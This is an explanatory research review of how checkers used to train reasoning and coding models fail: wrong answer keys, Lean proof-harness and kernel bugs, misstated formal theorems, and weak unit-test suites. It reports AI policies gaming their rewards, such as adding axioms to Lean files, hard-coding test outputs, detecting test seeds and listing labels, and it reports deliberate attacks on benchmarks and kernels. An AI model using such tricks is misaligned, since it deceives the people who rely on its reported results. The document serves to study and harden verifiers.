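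However, the original 1.5B model accepted 23.6% of empty symbols, and the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to discover the exploit. If so, the 2.3-point gain on DeepScaleR may not hold with a stronger policy. Whether that risk is worth taking also depends on the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model checker matters most when answers are hard to verify, and much less for data with many numerical competition answers.

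### Who wrote the key

Answer keys contain errors. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 school-level word problems from the GSM8K test set and checked those where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the key. It reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports a 15% error rate, based on manual inspection, in an open training set compiled from other collections. Almost all of the questions in that set that looked easy but were labeled "Hard" and had no worked solution had wrong answers. These questions may have seemed hard only because correct solutions could not earn the reward. Developers who select problems that models often fail will therefore tend to select ones with wrong keys.

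Keys can also be incomplete. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to re-check the labels from *Spurious Rewards* and found that the key left out valid answers in 9.0% of cases.

The damage from a wrong answer in the key depends on whether the policy ever produces that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong entry *inactive* if the policy never produces it and *active* if it sometimes does. An inactive entry makes the checker reject every output, so the problem provides no training signal, while an active entry makes the checker reward a mistake. They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 problems with each kind, taking the active entries from the policy's own wrong answers. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8 on six mathematics benchmarks.

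| Share of wrong entries | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active entries were worse at every level, though the difference was small in the middle of the range. Models also differ in how many of their own errors can be used as labels before performance degrades. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen withstood 70% of such labels on mathematics, while Llama degraded at 50%.

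The source of an answer key matters as well as its error rate. Keys come from competition organisers, textbook writers, simulations and language models. A typing slip in a textbook will rarely match what a policy writes, so it will rarely reward a wrong answer. A language model that writes a key is more likely to make the same mistakes as the policy, especially if the two share training data or one descends from the other. The reward then carries the policy's errors even though the comparison program doesn't share them.

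Using a model to clean a human-written key can introduce the same problem. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, found wrong answers in its data and used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to solve each question. It kept a question if a second model judged that the solution's answer matched the key. About 80% passed on the first attempt, and another 8% passed when any of four further attempts matched.

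Suppose a filter keeps a question if at least one of a model's five attempts matches the key. If the key is wrong and the model makes the same mistake 30% of the time, the chance that the question stays is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. If the key is right but the model solves the problem only 5% of the time, the chance is 23%. The filter removes wrong keys that no model would reproduce, but it keeps many that match mistakes models share, and it discards most of the hardest valid problems. The search in *KisMATH* would also miss shared mistakes, since o3 could reveal an error only by disagreeing with the key.

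### What a policy can exploit

A policy can match a correct key without solving the problem. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a group of eight guesses has a 90% chance of containing at least one success for GRPO to reinforce. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the chance is 0.8%. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a multiple-choice physics question about two pairs of magnets, where the model treated two south poles as attracting each other but still chose the correct option. Developers can remove most of the reward for guessing by using questions with many possible answers.

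A policy can raise its reward more easily by formatting its answers correctly than by solving more problems. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a scheme from a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 that gives 1 point for correct format and −1 otherwise. It then adds 2 points for a right answer, subtracts 1.5 for one that doesn't match the key, and subtracts 2 for one that the program cannot read. On a problem the policy never solves, a correctly formatted wrong answer scores −0.5 and a badly formatted, unreadable one scores −3, so training favours correct formatting. This incentive disappears once every output is correctly formatted, but the higher reward can still make a policy look better at mathematics when it has only learned to present its answers.

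The largest weakness of answer matching is that it accepts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Gupta and Joshi count this as a false acceptance if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators found errors in 32.2% of solutions with correct final answers on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and in 51.8% on the harder Omni-MATH. Those solutions came from older models, so current rates may differ. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes the same fault in a model trained on final answers alone. Some of its solutions contained invalid steps and then stated the correct result, such as $x = 1003$, without deriving it.

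On their access-control task, Arunkumar and colleagues found that checking the decision alone ranked the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The policy still has to produce the right answer, which limits how far the reward can drift from accuracy on problems that are hard to guess. But matching the key gives almost no independent signal about whether people can rely on the reasoning.

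## Proof checkers

A proof checker tests the reasoning, while answer matching tests only the final answer. The policy writes a complete proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The policy therefore cannot earn the reward by stating the right conclusion after bad reasoning.

The best-known language of this kind is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls it the most popular among mathematicians. Its library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite. People used to translate proofs into such languages by hand, and translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of human labour. Models now do much of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line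 Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its system had generated in 11 days.

### What the kernel certifies

Programming languages use *types* to distinguish numbers from text. Lean also represents mathematical statements as types, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that $n + 0 = n$ for every natural number $n$ is a function that takes a number and returns a proof of the equation for that number. To check a proof, Lean works out the object's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement.

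People and models usually write *tactics*, commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", rather than writing these objects directly. A part of Lean called the elaborator carries out the tactics and assembles the object. The elaborator is complicated and may contain mistakes, so Lean passes the finished object to the *kernel*, the small core program that checks it from scratch. As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel has to reject bad proofs on its own, whatever the elaborator sends it.

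A proof can also depend on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and a command lists the axioms that any theorem depends on. An author can leave part of a proof unfinished with a placeholder called "sorry", which appears in the same list.

When a working kernel accepts a proof, that proof establishes the formal statement from the given axioms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls the kernel a trust boundary because no step before or after it carries the same guarantee. A reward can be false if the harness did not ensure that the kernel checked the intended theorem, if the kernel has a bug, or if the formal statement does not express the original problem.

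### A harness that left the file open

A training run at the Chinese company Meituan shows how much damage a gap in the harness can do. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. Their harness required the file to compile in Lean without errors and the target theorem to match the one they had set. The model could edit everything else in the file, because legitimate proofs often need their own imports, definitions and helper lemmas.

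Around step 80, the pass rate on the training problems surged. The team found that the policy was using its control over the rest of the file to cheat. They wrote a parser that turns each file into a syntax tree and checks it for tricks such as adding new axioms or changing the context in which Lean reads the theorem. They then added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80.

They then took a version of the policy from each run, had each write proofs for 1,024 training problems, and applied the checks one after another.

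| Proofs that pass | Step 100, old reward | Step 96, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The syntax tree also shows no cheating | 286 | 499 |

If the strictest check is right, 713 of the 999 proofs that earned the old reward (71.4%) were false. The repaired reward went to 499 proofs, none of them false by that check. The old checks would have rewarded 702 proofs from the same policy that produced those 499, and 203 of the 702 (28.9%) were false by the strictest check.

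The old checks' false acceptance rate $a$ varied greatly with the policy they scored. They accepted 713 of 738 invalid proofs from the first policy (96.6%) and 203 of 525 from the second (38.7%). An audit of the harness on an honest policy's failures could have found an even lower rate. The cheating also displaced real skill, since the first policy wrote 43% fewer valid proofs than the second. Relying on the old checks would have meant picking the wrong policy, because the checks passed 97.6% of the first policy's proofs and 68.6% of the second's.

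The syntax-tree check looks for known kinds of cheating, so the 499 may include cheats it doesn't recognise, and it may reject a legitimate proof that resembles a cheat. The second policy still produced 203 proofs that failed only this check, perhaps because it had already begun to cheat by step 80 and sixteen steps were too few to unlearn cheating.

A different flaw affected DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an earlier model for writing Lean proofs. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one proof-search tactic could leave a hidden gap in a proof. If a second kind of error followed, Lean stopped before the kernel checked the theorem and reported no problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Three proofs don't establish that training had reinforced exploiting this bug, but a harness that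 treats the absence of an error message as success would have rewarded it.

A harness can also accept a false proof if it relies on more than the kernel. Lean has an option to settle some questions by running compiled code, which is faster but makes the proof depend on the compiler. While testing GPT-5.6 for code review, the security firm Trail of Bits found a function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. The firm's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this mismatch to give a very short "proof" of the theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. A careful harness would have rejected the proof anyway, because the list of axioms showed that it relied on compiled code.

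Lean's developers have since released *comparator*, a program that checks proofs from untrusted authors. It compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, permits only a conservative set of axioms, and rechecks an exported copy of the proof outside the process that built it. These checks address most of the gaps described so far.

Harness gaps cause little shared error, because a policy's ordinary mistakes, such as citing a lemma that doesn't exist or skipping a case, still make the proof fail. But the gaps are very exploitable, since one trick can work on almost every problem, regardless of the mathematics. Meituan's policy found such tricks within about 80 steps.

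### Two kernels and a false disproof

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language.

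Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's kernel had failed to check one argument in a certain kind of data-type definition. De Moura's team pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) states that Comparator offered no protection because the flaw survived the export of the proof.

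Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a separate bug and failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in that argument. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, so the disproof passed only a week-old version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

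Separate implementations of a proof checker protect well against accidental errors but much less against an adversary, even if their mistakes are statistically independent. Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept one flawed proof in a million, and their mistakes are unrelated. A policy that makes random errors would have to write about a trillion flawed proofs to get one past both. A deliberate search can instead find a bug in each kernel separately, then write a proof that uses both. If the bugs are compatible, the work required is closer to the sum of the two searches than to their product.

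They are not always statistically independent either. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its author had carried over that part of the official kernel's design. In August, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that nanoda also had, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers had separately made the same mistakes.

### A summer of kernel bugs

The Collatz bug was one of several found in the kernel. A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting Hulin's bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was not vulnerable to it. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with a model specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes. The next release notes, The Lean Language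 Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), list five bugs that threatened soundness, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Two of the five could let a false proof past comparator unless the user also ran another kernel.

Eleven days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) announced more fixes. OpenAI's internal models had found one of the flaws, and an OpenAI agent had written two working exploits for it. The table shows how nanoda handled five of the summer's bugs.

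| Release with the fix | What Lean's kernel got wrong | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Left an argument unchecked | Yes, in an old version, through a different bug |
| 10 August | Missed some types that could turn out to be propositions | No |
| 21 August | Judged equality differently depending on earlier comparisons | No |
| 21 August | Misjudged whether a term was a proposition | Yes, through the same flaw |
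| 21 August | Corrupted memory when a counter overflowed | No |

These results bear on a dispute about whether a second kernel is worth having. Two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared the extra checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when you need it. De Moura, however, concluded from the same case that the second kernel had made the attack harder, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of the two programs. He also stressed that the bug was in the program, not in Lean's theory.

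The three "No" rows in the table support de Moura's position. Researchers built these exploits on purpose, so the rows show that nanoda would have stopped such proofs, but not that it has stopped one in ordinary use. The two "Yes" rows show why one additional kernel is not enough against a capable search.

By October, Lean's developers had added more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, optionally using four kernels besides the official one. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of "false" if set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes of the kind that caused the Collatz bug.

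The guarantee covers con-leche's algorithm. A bug in the compiler or the supporting software could still make the running program go wrong, so the developers translated con-leche into Rust as con-ron and proved that con-ron follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to affect both languages' compilers. But both kernels rely on the same consistency proof, which the official kernel checked. If the official kernel wrongly accepted the proof, or if the theorem is misstated, neither kernel's guarantee holds.

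Fixes also help a training run only if its harness uses a version that includes them. The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs came from Lean 4.9.0. Wang and colleagues used a server for Lean 4.15, which predates the fix for the tactic bug and all of that summer's kernel fixes. Lean and mathlib change quickly, and old problem sets can stop compiling within months. A developer may therefore keep an old version, including its known bugs, so that existing training data still compiles.

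The kernel and a policy share very few errors. The kernel applies the same fixed rules to every step, however hard the mathematics or plausible the argument. Its flaws are exploitable in principle, but they usually require a precise construction that a policy is unlikely to write by chance. None of the kernel exploits described here came from a reinforcement-learning run. But models can search for bugs deliberately, and a policy that found one could use it on every problem. De Moura's reaction to the Collatz case was "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

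### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel in a secure harness cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives a two-line attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed.

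Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used sets of Lean problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They ran automatic checks on 10,318 problems, counting different releases separately, and got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as a division whose denominator might be zero. The software certified 398 of them as defects, for instance by finding numbers that make the statement false. These counts can't serve as error rates, because many problems appear in several releases and one problem can trigger several warnings. Half of the certified findings, 199, arise because ProverBench used axioms where it should have used statements to prove, which lets a policy "prove" an axiom by citing it.

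Many of the other defects come from a small difference between ordinary mathematics and Lean.

A *missing hypothesis* can make a true claim false. One CombiBench problem takes 997 points in a plane, joins every pair with a line segment and colours each midpoint red. The task is to prove there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version did not require the 997 points to be different. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so no proof exists.

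Another CombiBench problem became a *vacuous theorem* in translation, meaning that its assumptions cannot all be true. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is $N$, and the translation expressed "shortest" by saying that no natural number below $N$ is a period. But moving a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period, and the assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a policy could prove the theorem without reasoning about words.

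*Truncated subtraction* arises because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0. One FormalMath problem asks for a proof that the numbers of the form $a^2 + 1$ are a proper subset of those of the form $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive integers. The first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and the second has the same numbers but also contains 1. But Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0, so when $b$ is 1 the second formula gives 5 instead of 2. It also gives 5 when $b$ is 2 or 3, so in Lean the second set contains neither 1 nor 2. The first set still contains 2, so the claim is false in Lean.

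Truncation can also make a hard statement trivial. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it by testing whether a truncated difference is zero instead of testing equality. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, 6 − 20 becomes 0. All six kernel checks in the online version of comparator correctly accepted the proof, because it proves the statement as written. Karazoupis tested 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers, and the pair was a false solution for all but one.

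### How bad statements affect training

Statements that are too strong lower a model's score, while those that are too weak raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems with certified defects, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Correcting ProofNet's weakened statements instead lowered the pass rates.

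In GRPO training, an unprovable statement is harmless on its own, because every output fails and the problem gives no signal. But if the harness has a gap, an output that exploits it can be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and the update then strongly favours the exploit. Unprovable statements therefore make any exploit easier to learn, because no valid proof can also earn the reward.

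When a formal statement is weak or vacuous, a model can be rewarded for a proof that does not solve the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, resolved a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof. A policy could learn to look for contradictory assumptions or missing conditions in general, but this strategy works only on defective statements, so its value depends on how common they are in the training data.

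### When a model writes the statement

Large training sets need far more formal statements than experts can write, so developers have models translate ordinary problems into Lean. Wang and colleagues check these translations in two ways: Lean tests whether the statement is well formed, and a language model alone judges whether it means the same as the original. If the translator and the judge misread a phrase in the same way, the mistranslation passes, and even a flawless proof checker will then reward proofs of the wrong statement.

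Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how well models spot such errors by asking about six kinds of error in each of 92 problems whose defects people had already identified. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. As a filter, it would throw away many good translations and let through 9% of the bad ones. Both models tested were better at noticing a wrong definition than a change in the meaning of the translated claim.

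The experiment didn't measure how often a judge misses the errors of a related translator, which is the rate that matters for shared error. Suppose a translator gets 100 statements wrong. A judge that misses 9% of errors at random would let through about nine of them. But if 30 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, it would let through at least those 30, and testing the judge on mistakes from other sources might never reveal this.

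Selection can then make the problem worse. When Wang and colleagues build their training data, they try to prove one translation of a problem and, if that fails, try another. This helps when the first translation is unprovable, but it also favours translations that are too easy. Suppose 10% of the translations that pass the judge are too weak, and the prover succeeds on all of these and on 20% of the faithful ones. Weak statements then make up 0.10/(0.10 + 0.18), or 36%, of the proved ones. If the problems are harder and the prover succeeds on only 2% of faithful statements, the share rises to 85%.

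The team's evaluation had the same dependence. They found official benchmark statements that did not match the original problems and replaced them with their own model's translations. This may well have fixed real defects, but the model's score now depends partly on its own reading of the problems.

A successful translation also doesn't show that the original written argument is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with the Lean version published alongside it, and found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement. But if a policy were rewarded for a written proof whenever a model could produce a Lean version, it would earn credit for the translator's repairs. Bastounis and colleagues also proved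 that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This worst-case result doesn't show how often translations of school or competition problems go wrong.

Human review of the statement is the obvious independent check, and for a competition problem it may take only a few minutes. It gets harder as the mathematics becomes more advanced. The Xena post describes the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To understand the theorem's statement, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Reviewers also need to check which theorem the code states. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about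 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Proof checking is most exposed to shared error in the formal statement, and the degree of exposure depends on who writes it. A fixed statement written by a careful human is unlikely to contain the policy's own misunderstandings. A policy that only writes proofs can exploit only the defects in the statements it is given, but if it also writes the statements and a model judges whether they are faithful, it can learn to write easily proved statements that the judge accepts even if they are unfaithful.

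### Proofs about software

Proof checkers can also test claims about programs, where the formal statement has to describe both the program and the property it should have. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 work on CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. CPython is mostly written in C, so agents first rewrote its functions in Lean, line by line. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

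The kernel certifies those theorems for the Lean copies under their stated assumptions. One function counts the numbers in a range, given its start, end and step. Every proof about it assumes that the step is not zero. The project leaves out code such as memory bookkeeping.

Within those limits, the proofs gave the model information it did not already have. Writing them forced the agents to specify what each function does in unusual cases, and the work produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory. The match between the Lean copies and the C program has weaker support, because it rests on tests and an agent's review. If a copy differs from the original on an untested input, every theorem about the copy still holds, but the real program can fail.

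## Unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. When developers train a model to program, the checker is usually a suite of such tests, and the model is rewarded when its program passes all of them. The suite covers only a few inputs, so a wrong program passes if it fails only on inputs that aren't tested.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives an extreme example. The task was to fix how Django, a framework for building websites, handled binary data held in a Python object called a memoryview. One patch returns the word "memoryview" whatever the object holds, and it passes because the tests happen to put that word in the object.

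If a program gives wrong results on 5% of inputs, three tests with random inputs miss the fault 86% of the time, while 105 tests miss it 0.5% of the time. But people mostly test typical inputs, and many faults affect only unusual ones, so a large suite can still miss a fault that one well-chosen input would expose.

### What larger suites revealed

HumanEval and MBPP are older sets of short Python problems. In 2023 the EvalPlus project generated many more tests for both. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's test suites 80-fold cut models' scores by up to 28.9%. They also report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions, so a program that disagrees with the reference may still be correct.

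MBPP has about 3 tests per problem, and EvalPlus adds about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) sampled 16 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the added ones.

These failures were concentrated in about a third of the problems, mostly the same ones for different models. Zhang repeated the measurement with small models from DeepSeek and Meta, and the failure share per problem correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between models. A developer who switched to another model would therefore run into many of the same gaps.

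### Patches that pass without fixing the issue

SWE-bench Verified has 500 larger programming tasks from real projects, each pairing a reported issue with tests from the project's own fix. For 49 of these tasks, Rajan gave a Claude model the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. The model tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Another model then wrote a script that ran each passing patch and the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan calls a task *hackable* if a passing patch and the reference fix give different results on any input.

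| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Results differ on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last row is closest to training, since a policy doesn't normally see the reference fix. The right-hand column is the safer estimate, because a valid patch can differ from the reference in cases the issue never mentions. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten.

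When the attacker had not seen the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix. The model may have memorized it, or it may have been the shortest patch that passed. If the latter is true, a weak suite can still train a policy to write correct code, because solving the problem is often the easiest way to pass.

Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks built for training. Of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result, two were hackable and two more may have been, though their passing patches appeared to follow the same approach as the reference.

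To see what agents submit, Rajan examined solutions that had passed the tests and that developers had then used as training data. In the first set, which had helped train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, Rajan tested 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix. On inputs described in the issue, 169 of them (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference. A reviewing model classified 60 of those (6.9% of the 873) as wrong and most of the rest as harmless. One of the wrong patches detected the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a table.

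The same procedure found that 5.4% of patches in R2E-Gym's training data were wrong, as were 2.3% in a newer set from Nvidia. No person labelled these cases, and a second model's review of the R2E-Gym data would put its figure between 6.4% and 10.5%.

Estimates from other methods differ widely. On DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong, but reports that TestJack, another auditing system, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts there. TestJack writes a new test for a requirement that the patch may violate and keeps the test if the reference passes it. Rajan also required that the patch give a different result on a stated requirement and that three model reviews agree. The two audits also used different models and attempts, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

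### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests can also require more than the task does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description left open. For one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one reference fix resolved three issues, but the task described only one. OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks make up at least 16% of it.

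A false rejection of this kind can reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. GRPO training on such a task would reward only outputs that recall the original fix, so it would strengthen recall instead of programming skill.

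OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and an automated review with a final human check found 27.4% broken. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the human reviewers named as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. The automated review did so in 4.1%.

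The benchmark's maintainers then spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 tasks. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and still found 23 hackable. One passing patch was a table of the 16 queries that the tests use. Another was meant to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two in the tests. A deliberate search for wrong programs can evidently find gaps in the tests that careful reading misses.

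### What training does with a leaky suite

Zhang tested whether such gaps harm a policy, using a design fixed in advance. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B trained on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. One copy's reward came from the original tests, and the other's came from the extra tests. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 other problems.

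The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On the other problems, the policy trained on them ended only 0.20 points behind, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. This is limited reassurance because training improved both policies by less than three points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of the gain.

About 15% of the outputs that earned the reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. The failure rate was 45.9% on problems where the untrained model had already exposed a gap and 2.1% on the rest. Zhang then classified all 2,821 failing outputs using human-approved rules. Only 47.6% contained wrong code. The others failed for reasons such as mistakes in the extra tests, invalid test inputs or time limits. Counting the programs that fail a stricter suite can therefore overstate the original suite's false acceptances by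 a factor of two.

The false acceptances did not become more common during training. Zhang checked for an increase again in 800-step runs with the DeepSeek and Meta models and found none. The evidence is stronger for the DeepSeek model, because the test on the Meta model would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. The untrained models already produced most of the recurring wrong results, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the policy to look for gaps in the tests.

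In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. Their tasks describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the labels. This works like a unit-test suite in which the model can see every test.

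The policy can pass without finding a rule if it lists every eastbound train by name, as in "train0 is eastbound". Helff and colleagues detected this by renaming the trains and cars and running the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but an answer that mentions train0 fails. The table shows results for selected models on the 250 hardest tasks.

| Model | Found a rule that survives renaming | Passed only with the original names |
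|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

These figures come from testing finished models, and Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The open OLMo models offer better evidence about training. OLMo-3 32B never used the shortcut in 1,000 tasks, while OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times.

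The group then trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model once with each checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250, after which the reward kept rising and the score levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the group used the renamed tasks for the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

The two studies probably differ because only one offered the policy a general shortcut. Listing the labels works on every training task, so each success makes the trick more likely on the others. A wrong MBPP program passes because of a gap in the tests for that one problem, so the policy learns little from it that helps on other problems. In the largest recurring case that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. This fits the controlled experiments with triggers, where a policy exploited an error only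 if it could reproduce the trigger often enough.

Model size and training length could also explain the difference. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, while the OLMo model was several times larger and had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. No experiment has yet added a general shortcut to Zhang's set-up and kept everything else the same.

The renaming check can also miss answers that list each eastbound train's full description, such as "has a short red car and a long blue car", instead of its name. Such answers pass as long as no westbound train fits one of the descriptions. A policy trained for longer might learn to write them.

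### Tests that a model writes

Developers need far more test suites than people can write, so they increasingly ask models for them. If the model misreads a task, its program and its tests may contain the same mistake. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this hides a bug. Five models wrote ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks. For each problem, the researchers chose the wrong program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests, excluding any that failed more than half.

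Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty program. A test suite caught the fault if it had a test that the faulty program failed and the reference program passed. The tests caught about 25% of the faults when the model saw only the task description, and about 14% when it wrote them in the same conversation as the code. All five models did worse in the second case, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points. Asking them to reason step by step about the tests did not help.

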